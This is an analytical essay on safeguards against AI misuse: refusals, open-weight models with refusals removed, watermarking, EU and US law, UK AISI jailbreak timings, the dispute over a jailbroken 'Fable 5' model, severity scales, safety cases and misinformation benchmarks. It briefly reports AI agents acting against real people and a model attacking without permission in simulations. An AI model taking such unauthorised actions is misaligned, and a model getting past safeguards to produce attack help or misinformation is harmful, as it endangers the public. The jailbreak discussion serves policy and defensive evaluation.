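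These results weaken the distribution argument for conversations more than for articles. A one-to-one conversation used to require a person's time. The median canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations over a career, while software can hold many at once. But a campaign would still have to find people willing to spend 15 minutes arguing with its chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. A company whose chatbot is already widely used doesn't have to find them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and the model is a sensible place to intervene in these conversations because the accuracy of what people read depends heavily on how the developer trained and instructed it.

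However, a refusal would not have prevented the persuasion in the experiments, because the researchers simply instructed commercial models to persuade people by giving them information, which a charity or political party might legitimately do.

### Models without refusals

Safeguards on a hosted service also don't affect models that run elsewhere. Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking* that attackers take the easiest route. People already share capable open-weight models with the refusals removed, so an attacker can download one and avoid the filters of commercial services.

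Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, tested such a model for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga whose publications do not represent NATO's views. With help from Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, they ran adversarial prompts against eight models in automated loops. Some prompts were direct requests, and others used several kinds of jailbreak. They sought misinformation, other harmful content such as help with crime or illegal weapons, and toxic language. Each score is the share of prompts that led the model to give an answer that broke policy. The table shows five of the eight models.

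| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Open-weight model with refusals removed | 80% | 74.5% |

The model without refusals scored 44 points above DeepSeek-R1 on harmful content but only about 6 points above it on misinformation. A propagandist would have had little reason to seek out a modified model, since unmodified ones from Google and DeepSeek scored nearly as high. But Claude and GPT-5 resisted most of the same prompts, so developers can evidently train models to refuse much more of this material than some do.

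The exact percentages warrant some caution because Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not report how many prompts they used, how they judged the answers, or how the modified model scored before the change. The modified model scored only 80% on misinformation even without refusals, so the score probably reflects more than willingness to answer, such as whether the answer was usable. Newer models have since replaced the Claude and GPT models in the test. The report also describes a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine that reached more than 85,000 people, but it presents this as an illustration and does not explain how the reach was measured, so the example is poor evidence of how far such material spreads.

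A classifier, an account ban or a certificate for a hosted model has no effect on somebody who runs a different, open-weight model at home. The remaining option is to control what happens to the output.

### Marks of origin

Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that lists the camera or program that produced the file and any later edits. A digital signature makes the record hard to forge or alter unnoticed. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot does not copy it. Many genuine photographs have no such record, so a missing one is little evidence that an image is fake.

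A watermark is part of the content itself. In images, it can be a faint pattern spread across the pixels, which a detector can find after the metadata has gone. Developers design these patterns to survive resizing and compression, though heavier editing can destroy them. In text, one common design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at each token. The software then makes the model favour green tokens. Ordinary text is about half green, so a detector with the key counts the green tokens $g$ among all $T$ tokens and calculates

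$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}.$$

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, $z$ is about 5.7, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million would score as high by chance. If someone rewords the text and the count falls to 110, $z$ is 1.4, and about one unmarked text in eleven would score as high. Short texts are also hard to identify. A 20-token post has a $z$ of only 1.8 even if 70% of its tokens are green, as in the original text.

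Both methods depend on cooperation, because the software around the model usually adds the mark, and a person who runs an open-weight model can leave that step out. A mark also shows where something came from, not whether it is true. A real photograph of a flood ten years ago can have accurate metadata and still mislead if the caption says the flood happened yesterday. Telling readers that a text came from an AI model may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

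Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers them too. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. A similar rule applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A propaganda outlet with an editor could try to claim that exemption.

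### Platforms and the law

Social media companies can look for campaigns without deciding whether each post is true. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend concentrating on coordination between accounts. A single post praising a herbal remedy proves nothing, but fifty new accounts that always appear together and agree with each other are suspicious whatever they write about. CaMeL has a similar advantage because it uses the source of a text instead of its meaning. However, AI models can make coordination between fake accounts harder to detect by giving each account its own history and style.

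The US Take It Down Act of 19 May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether they are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), this duty covers the image and known identical copies. The FTC enforces it with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

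If the number of copies online doubled every six hours, one image would become 256 before the 48-hour deadline. The victim also has to discover the image and report it, and an altered copy may need a new request. The act covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

The EU has gone further and banned the tools. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off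 their services.

Although the ban is an outside control, it works partly through safeguards inside the product. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that introduced it, distinguishes systems whose purpose is to make this material from general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The safeguards it lists include refusal training, filters, abuse detection and ways to report misuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so the law does not require a formal guarantee. Providers are also expected to plan for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only those that need no significant technical modification. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore be less responsible when someone else retrains it.

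Enforcement began slowly. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found nine of the biggest "nudifier" sites still online on the day the ban took effect. They might have complied by adding safeguards, but outsiders could not verify this. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (UA.News), citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act and that eleven other countries had only temporary ones. Enforcing the ban against sites hosted outside the EU will be even harder. One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites did not close voluntarily when it began.

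### Harm that has already happened

One objection to outside controls is that they often come too late. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report, says that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the EU's ban on non-consensual "nudification" apps by arguing that removing images after the harm is done is not nearly enough. This objection is strong against takedown, but weaker against an email scanner that can stop a phishing message before anybody reads it, or a platform that closes fake accounts before they gain followers. Nothing comparable to takedown exists for a biological weapon.

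Defenders of hosted safeguards also argue that these raise the cost of misuse even if some people get past them. How much they raise it depends on the alternatives. An attacker who can choose between a hosted model and an open-weight one pays

$$C=\min(C_{hosted},\,C_{open}),$$

where each $C$ is the cost of getting a usable result. If jailbreaking the hosted model costs $5,000 and an open-weight model does the job for $200, better safeguards that raise the first figure to $50,000 save nobody from this attacker. If no open-weight model can do the job, every dollar added to $C_{hosted}$ counts. False news articles are close to the first case, while the most difficult cyberattacks may be closer to the second, at least until open-weight models catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same comparison, which they call marginal risk. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models low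 for finding software flaws and substantial for intimate images, though the first judgement concerned much weaker models than today's.

The formula applies to people willing to look for the easiest route, but many people just use whatever is in front of them. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, contributed to the generation of millions of sexual images without consent. Tools for making such images had existed for years, so the additional harm came largely from putting one where huge numbers of people could use it without effort. If Grok had refused, many of those people would have been stopped, though a determined user could have gone elsewhere.

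Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out another advantage of hosted services. A company can review hundreds of requests from one account, and if a disinformation campaign later appears online, it can search its records for the text. This is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. But it works only while the propagandist keeps using the service, because someone who switches to a downloaded model leaves no such records.

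## How hard current safeguards are to break, and how much failure is acceptable

Safeguards on hosted models protect people only if breaking them is harder for an attacker than finding another tool. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have made jailbreaking hard enough, while critics reply that expert testers still break every system they try. The two sides disagree partly about whether jailbreaking is getting harder, and partly about how much failure anyone should accept from a model that could help with a serious attack.

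### UK AISI's record

The best public evidence on how hard safeguards are to break comes from UK AISI, which has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its red team reports each jailbreak to the developer, who tries to fix it. Davies, who leads the team, measures difficulty by how long an attack takes. He compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for the second, about forty times as long.

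The table adds results from 2026. Those for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from CNAS, and those for GPT-5.6 from OpenAI.

| System | Date of report | What UK AISI achieved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | 2025 | Jailbreak, using a public attack | About 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | 2025 | Jailbreak | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Universal jailbreak | Within 6 hours |
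| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Jailbreak for single exchanges, then for long tasks with tools | Hours, then days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round | Often within hours |

The rise from minutes to hours was real progress, but the later results do not clearly continue it, and they are hard to compare because the topics, the testers' access and the attack methods all changed. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks of well-defended systems using only the responses an outside user can see. A safeguard that withstands this method for six hours is stronger than one that withstood older methods for as long, but the public is no better protected than before if attackers can also use the new method.

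Davies attributes most of the improvement in models' resistance to jailbreaks to the money and effort companies have put into particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more capable. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Developers therefore cannot expect each new model to be harder to jailbreak without further work on safeguards, and safeguards for topics that get little of this work may not improve much.

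His figures show that protection can be uneven even within a single model. The team took around five hours to jailbreak one model for the biological requests that its developer had specially guarded against, but around 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also varied widely between companies, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others. OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about protection against misinformation, so a propagandist would probably need closer to 10 minutes than five hours to jailbreak a model.

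This also explains why public claims about jailbreaks seem to conflict. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse on the same day that somebody posts a screenshot of its new model writing something toxic. The screenshot doesn't show whether the same method would work on a protected topic, or whether the answer was accurate enough to use. Such posts remain unconfirmed until somebody reproduces the method. There are few official channels for confirming them because most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone and allows publication once the researcher and the company agree on timing, but it covers only cybersecurity and doesn't pay for reports.

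There is less evidence about the newest models. UK AISI's list of research posts up to 23 November 2026 includes no jailbreak of a model later than GPT-5.6. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra covers attacks that the model carried out in simulations without permission, not jailbreaks. AISI also lost testing time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in which AI agents acted against real people, and was able to resume most evaluations by 1 October. The lack of a published jailbreak is therefore only weak evidence that newer models are harder to break.

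### What a few hours are worth

Seven hours of a specialist's time would cost $1,400 at an assumed $200 an hour, which plenty of criminals could afford. But few people have the skills of UK AISI's team, and the seven hours don't include the two years the team had already spent building its methods. Someone without that experience might need months or never succeed. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team is looking for better ones.

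Once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. Suppose a specialist spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with 99 other people. The average time spent is then about four minutes per person. If the specialist keeps it private, or the developer blocks it before it spreads, the other 99 still have to do the full work themselves. The time it takes to find a jailbreak therefore matters less when the jailbreak spreads quickly than when its finder has reason to keep it private.

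The testers' access also affects the result. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed UK AISI its classifiers' live labels, the exact wording of its policy, and the written reasoning of its safety monitor. OpenAI gave this access to find weaknesses before release. The reported hours therefore probably understate how long the same experts would need without it.

However, the jailbreaks were serious. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing code to exploit them, and they did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. By the launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI had reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

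Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, with similar inside access. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. These repairs are useful, but they don't show whether new attacks became harder to find. If every round still ended with a new universal jailbreak after a few hours, each repair removed one attack without noticeably slowing the search for the next. To show that jailbreaks were taking longer to find, OpenAI would need to report how many hours each round took.

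### What automated search adds

OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. An attacker may not have to spend that much, since OpenAI tried several search methods and was looking for as many weaknesses as it could find. UK AISI's experts needed only hours to find attacks that worked well, although OpenAI had at least as much access to its own system. Human skill or a better choice of method can evidently replace a great deal of computing power.

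The best attack's initial success rate of 10.0% is more worrying than it looks, because a task in the cybersecurity benchmark can involve hundreds of interactions and the jailbreak has to keep getting past the safeguards. If a task takes 100 interactions, one block ends it and each interaction has the same independent chance $r$ of getting through, then

$$r^{100}=0.1,$$

which gives an $r$ of about 98%. So an attack that finishes one task in ten may get through almost every time it meets the safeguards.

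The same calculation is a reason for caution about the fall to 0%. If the repairs lowered $r$ from 98% to 90%, the chance of completing 100 interactions would fall to about one in 38,000, and a normal-sized test would record 0%. But someone who needed only one answer would still get it nine times out of ten. OpenAI's figure is therefore good evidence that the repairs stopped this attack from completing long cyber tasks, but much weaker evidence that they stopped it from working on short requests.

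### Why the government acted on Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 forced Anthropic and the US government to decide how much failure they would tolerate. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous hacking abilities. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given anyone some of the access that Anthropic had restricted to the vetted group.

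*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon researchers who were testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors.

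On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to a source close to the company, the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. That evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving them access as an export. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

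Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, even after Anthropic told them that other public models could do the same things. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made their case most fully in public. He said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to repair them or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that anything that let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call minor, especially since Anthropic had lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as one.

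Concerns about who might get the model also influenced the decision, so the suspension is imperfect evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that access without such a threat. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about the risk that technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

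Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later denied that the order was based on a phone call. He told a congressional hearing that the government had made its own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require a review.

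### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic disputed both the seriousness of the jailbreak and the standard the government had applied. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said it had seen the technique find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new model.

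That last argument is persuasive if any bypass would trigger a recall, because UK AISI has broken every model it has tested. But the government said it was concerned about a bypass that gave access to unusually dangerous abilities. To meet that narrower standard, Anthropic would have to show that this jailbreak did not reach those abilities.

Anthropic later reported that several models less capable than Fable 5 found all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report when it tested them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing Fable 5 therefore did little to keep this particular help from anyone who wanted it.

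Katie Moussouris, a security expert, reached a similar view after reading the government's report at Anthropic's request. She said she was not being paid. In an interview with *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026), she described people asking Fable to help find and repair bugs, which is ordinary defensive work. Fable refused one request about deliberately insecure code but complied with a more routine one, and she called this "the model working as intended".

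Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the published details support that conclusion for the reported cases. They do not show what else the bypass might have produced. Suppose a technique gets a model to find ten flaws that any model can find. The same technique might also work on an eleventh flaw that only Mythos can find, or the classifiers might detect the harder task and block it. Testing other models on the first ten flaws would not show which of these would happen.

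Accounts of Anthropic's response also differ. Lawfare argues that the company had prepared sensible safeguards but then dismissed the government's warning. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, which a source close to Anthropic denied. A developer can be right about the severity of a jailbreak and still handle the report badly. Anthropic's case for layered safeguards depends on fixing jailbreaks quickly, so officials had some reason to worry if the company seemed unwilling to fix this one.

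Anthropic also says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak by then, while CNAS reports that UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours. Both can be true, because CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal. But UK AISI extended it to long tasks within days, and such a jailbreak can help an attacker even if it works on only some types of request.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

The government first eased the controls on Mythos 5 with a letter of 26 June that let approved organisations use it without an export licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

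In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But that person would also trigger the classifier about 99 times, giving anyone monitoring the account many chances to notice. The classifier's main drawback is that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

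The 99% figure covers one known technique, much like OpenAI's 0%. The government does not seem to have required more than that from the classifier, although, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials had earlier insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Instead, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if Anthropic did not keep these promises or circumstances changed.

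According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already strong when the government forced the model offline. That makes it harder to explain the order by a general weakness in Fable's safeguards, though a system can be strong overall and still have one flaw that needs urgent fixing.

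A few days later, on 9 July, OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6, which it had first limited to vetted partners at the government's request. It did so even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are usually classified as more serious than the narrow jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. UK AISI's testers had inside access and OpenAI had blocked their specific attacks, whereas Amazon's researchers broke a public product. Even so, no published rule explains why Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks while GPT-5.6's release went ahead.

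Members of Congress from both parties criticised parts of the government's approach. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not think the process behind the limits on his company's release was optimal.

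### Scoring a jailbreak

Without an agreed scale, each side could call the jailbreak narrow or dangerous and mean something different. In July Anthropic published a draft five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to prioritize fixes for flaws in ordinary software.

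An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the results:

- Capability gain, the help beyond existing tools, scores up to 4, for output at an expert's level or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences.
- Breadth scores 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
- Ease of weaponization scores higher the less effort and skill with language models an attacker needs.
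- Discoverability gets full marks for a public technique and 0 for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret.

If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if a single output is very dangerous or the jailbreak cannot be fixed soon, but they cannot lower it.

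Suppose a researcher gets a model to find a critical flaw in the software of one brand of water pump. No other available tool can find the flaw, and an attacker could use it to cut off a city's water, so the capability gain is 4. The technique works on this flaw alone, so breadth is 0. It takes expert prompting and many retries, so ease of weaponization is low. The researcher reports it privately to the developer, so discoverability is 0. The total is not much more than 4, but the assessor could still raise the level because the flaw is so serious.

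If the researcher's notes leak, discoverability rises to its maximum and the total rises with it, although the model has not changed. If ordinary scanners can find the same flaw a year later, the capability gain falls to 0 and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, however many people know about it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell would have been serious before the flaw was discovered, but would make no difference today.

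On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score at or near 0 for capability gain. A government assessor who thought the technique could reach the abilities unique to Mythos would score it much higher. The scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed about one measurable thing, though it would not have settled the disagreement. It would also have led both sides to the same test, trying the technique on vulnerabilities that other models cannot find.

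Risk is normally the likelihood of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so it should be small if either is very small. Because this scale adds the scores instead, a jailbreak that provides little new help could get a higher total than a secret one with severe consequences if it is broad, easy to use and public. The assessor can raise a score to partly correct for this, but doing so brings back some of the judgement that the scale is supposed to replace.

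CNAS proposes a similar scale that also includes depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out with tools. This fits UK AISI's findings on Fable 5, where a jailbreak for single exchanges took hours and one for longer work took days. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and judge their severity, whereas under Anthropic's draft a company could end up scoring the failures of its own product.

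### Safety cases for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from using a system in a particular setting stays below a stated level. It covers the whole system, including jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, whereas a severity score describes one known jailbreak. Engineers have long used safety cases for dangerous industrial plants and machines, and UK AISI published an example for safeguards against AI misuse in May 2025.

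A simple one for a chat model could estimate the number of severe incidents in a year as

$$R=N\times s\times u\times h.$$

$N$ is the number of people who try to misuse the model, $s$ is the share who get a working jailbreak, $u$ is the share of those whom monitoring fails to stop in time, and $h$ is the share of those not stopped who then cause severe harm they could not have caused without the model. Suppose the regulator accepts at most 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years. If $N$ = 1,000, $s$ = 0.2%, $u$ = 25% and $h$ = 10%, then $R$ is 0.05 incidents a year, which meets the limit even though two attackers a year find a jailbreak.

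If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, $s$ might rise to 50% until the developer blocks it, a rate equivalent to 12.5 incidents a year. One such jailbreak a year, blocked after three days, would add about 0.10 incidents and bring the annual total to 0.15, above the limit of 0.1. Blocking it within one day would add only about 0.03 and keep the total under the limit. In this example, a developer who could not make jailbreaks any harder to find could still meet the standard by responding faster, a trade-off that jailbreak times and severity scores don't measure.

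These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Red-teaming can help estimate $s$, but nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and $h$ depends on judgements about what people could do without the model. An optimistic developer could choose values that give the answer it wants. Still, a critic can challenge a particular value and see how much the conclusion changes, which is harder with a general claim that safeguards are strong.

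A safety case would also have made the consequences of the Fable 5 finding clearer. If Amazon's technique gave people only help they could get from weaker models, $h$ for that technique was close to zero, the estimate barely changed, and the classifier could have waited for an ordinary update. If the technique gave people access to abilities unique to Mythos, both $s$ and $h$ were higher than Anthropic had assumed, and withdrawing the model until the repair was ready would have been reasonable. Neither conclusion requires perfect safeguards, so a proof that some jailbreak always exists would not invalidate the safety case, but a theorem about how much effort it takes to find one could, because it would put a lower limit on $s$.

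How large $R$ can acceptably be is a policy question, not a technical one. Developers gain from a release and other people bear much of the risk, so there is a good argument for letting a regulator set the limit. The limit should depend on the harm. A few thousand extra spam emails a year might be tolerable, but a limit of one pandemic every ten years would be far too high.

### What would settle it

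To find out whether safeguards are getting harder to break, testers would have to keep everything but the safeguards as constant as possible. For each new model, UK AISI or another independent body could give equally skilled teams ordinary customer access, the best attack tools available at the time and the same set of tasks, then count the working hours until they found a universal jailbreak. If the median rose from ten hours to a hundred and then to a thousand over three generations, the developers' claim would be hard to dispute. If it stayed near ten, their spending would only have kept pace with the attackers.

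Estimates of how long it takes to find a jailbreak should include the hours spent by teams that failed. Suppose ten teams each work for up to 100 hours, and only three find a jailbreak, after 5, 10 and 15 hours. The successful teams took 10 hours on average, but all ten teams together spent 730 hours, or about 243 hours per jailbreak. Reporting only the successful times makes the system look much easier to break than it is. Leaving out the fastest team would make it look harder to break.

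Even if safeguards became harder to break, that would not show that they protect well enough. To check this, testers could try to complete whole projects through ordinary paid accounts, using harmless targets in place of real ones and without warning the company's monitoring staff. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, the rule of three would put the success rate for comparable attackers below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If 90 succeeded, the monitoring would be letting through at least 30% of attackers like these, and a safety case that assumed a much lower rate would fail. Some testers should start with a working universal jailbreak, because the developers argue that monitoring and account bans will stop even people who have one before they can do severe harm.

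## Whether misinformation can be defined well enough to block

A test of safeguards against hacking can have a clear result, because a program either breaks into a computer or fails to. Tests for misinformation seldom do, because someone has to judge whether the safeguard should have blocked each answer. That judgment can depend on the facts, the context and what the user intends to do with the text. A formal guarantee would need a definition that settles these judgments in advance.

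### One message, two senders

Suppose a model writes the message "Maria Lopez will keep our library open. Please vote for her on Thursday." A volunteer who posts it under her own name is campaigning in the ordinary way. A consultant who posts it from a hundred fake accounts is spreading disinformation even if every word is true, because readers will think a hundred separate people support Lopez.

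As with the phishing email, the volunteer and the consultant can send a model the same request. A guardrail needs information from outside the conversation to tell them apart.

A request for a hundred versions of the message would not supply that information, since a campaign with a hundred volunteers might want one for each. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attacks on a claim's content from attacks on the social context in which it spreads, such as comments, user profiles and bot behaviour. The consultant's false accounts are part of that social context, which a social media company can see but a chat model usually cannot.

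Plain factual claims can be hard to classify too. A report that a country has two cases of Marburg virus, a disease similar to Ebola, may be false on Monday and true by Friday, and a model that finished training months earlier would have to look it up to check. Even when the report is false, the user may want it for a hoax or for a novel.

Researchers can avoid these problems in a test by specifying the facts and the user's intent beforehand. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *JailNewsBench*, build on an earlier definition of fake news as articles that are deliberately and verifiably false and could mislead readers. They start with a real article and supply the malicious motive, so they know what is true and what the imaginary user wants, but a deployed model often has neither piece of information.

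### Three kinds of failure

Studies of misinformation from AI models often mix three failures that need different remedies. If a model refuses to write a false story that a city has moved its election to the following week, but writes it when the user rewords the request, the user has bypassed a safeguard. If the model writes the story on the first request, its safeguards may never have covered such requests. If a voter asks for the election date and the model gives the wrong one, the model has made a factual error.

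Only the bypass is a jailbreak, so even if developers made every model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, the gaps in coverage and the models' own errors would remain. Going by the published figures, gaps in coverage seem to account for a great deal of misinformation.

### Requests that safeguards did not cover

Kaneko and colleagues used GPT-5 to write roughly 300,000 instructions for turning real articles, from 34 regions and in 22 languages, into false ones. Each instruction called for invented details that would serve a financial, political, social or psychological motive. Native speakers checked the test set, which was a tenth of the instructions. The researchers gave nine models the instructions in plain form, with an added statement that the task was to write fake news, and with five kinds of jailbreak. The table shows how often four of the models answered instead of refusing.

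| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction that mentions fake news | Average with a jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 10.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude 4 | 47.3% | 11.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8% | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8% | 20.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 answered about half of the plain instructions, although they openly asked for fabrication. When the words "fake news" appeared, it answered only a tenth. Its safeguard therefore seems to respond more to the term "fake news" than to the request for fabrication. If every instruction that worked in plain form also worked with a jailbreak, then $51.2/75.3$, or 68%, of the successes in the last column did not need one. Perfect jailbreak resistance would then have lowered GPT-5's rate only from 75.3% to 51.2%.

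The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. In the NATO centre's test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the prompts, though Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also used jailbreaks. Both their prompts and their measure differed from those of Kaneko and colleagues. They counted answers that broke policy, while Kaneko and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal and scored its harm separately. The harm score averages eight criteria, including how biased an article is and how many people it could affect. Its rankings of articles had a correlation of 0.68 with people's rankings, so it captures part of what people mean by harm but is far from a precise definition.

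A shortage of training examples may explain some of the gap in coverage. Kaneko and colleagues found that, of the 417,787 examples in seven public safety datasets, 0.33% were about fake news, 4.20% about toxic content and 3.87% about social bias. But when they rewrote their instructions to ask for toxic or biased text instead, the success rate fell by only about 2 to 5 percentage points. Toxic content had more than twelve times as many examples as fake news and was only slightly better protected, so adding examples of fake news might not help much by itself. The count also leaves out the private data that companies train on.

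In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned them into 440 requests for articles, none of which used a jailbreak. They translated the requests into eight languages and swapped in the names of people, places and groups from 195 countries. They call the resulting 669,280 prompts GlobalLies. Llama 3.3 70B answered every prompt and also judged whether each answer complied. In a smaller test, its judgements had matched human labels about 90% of the time.

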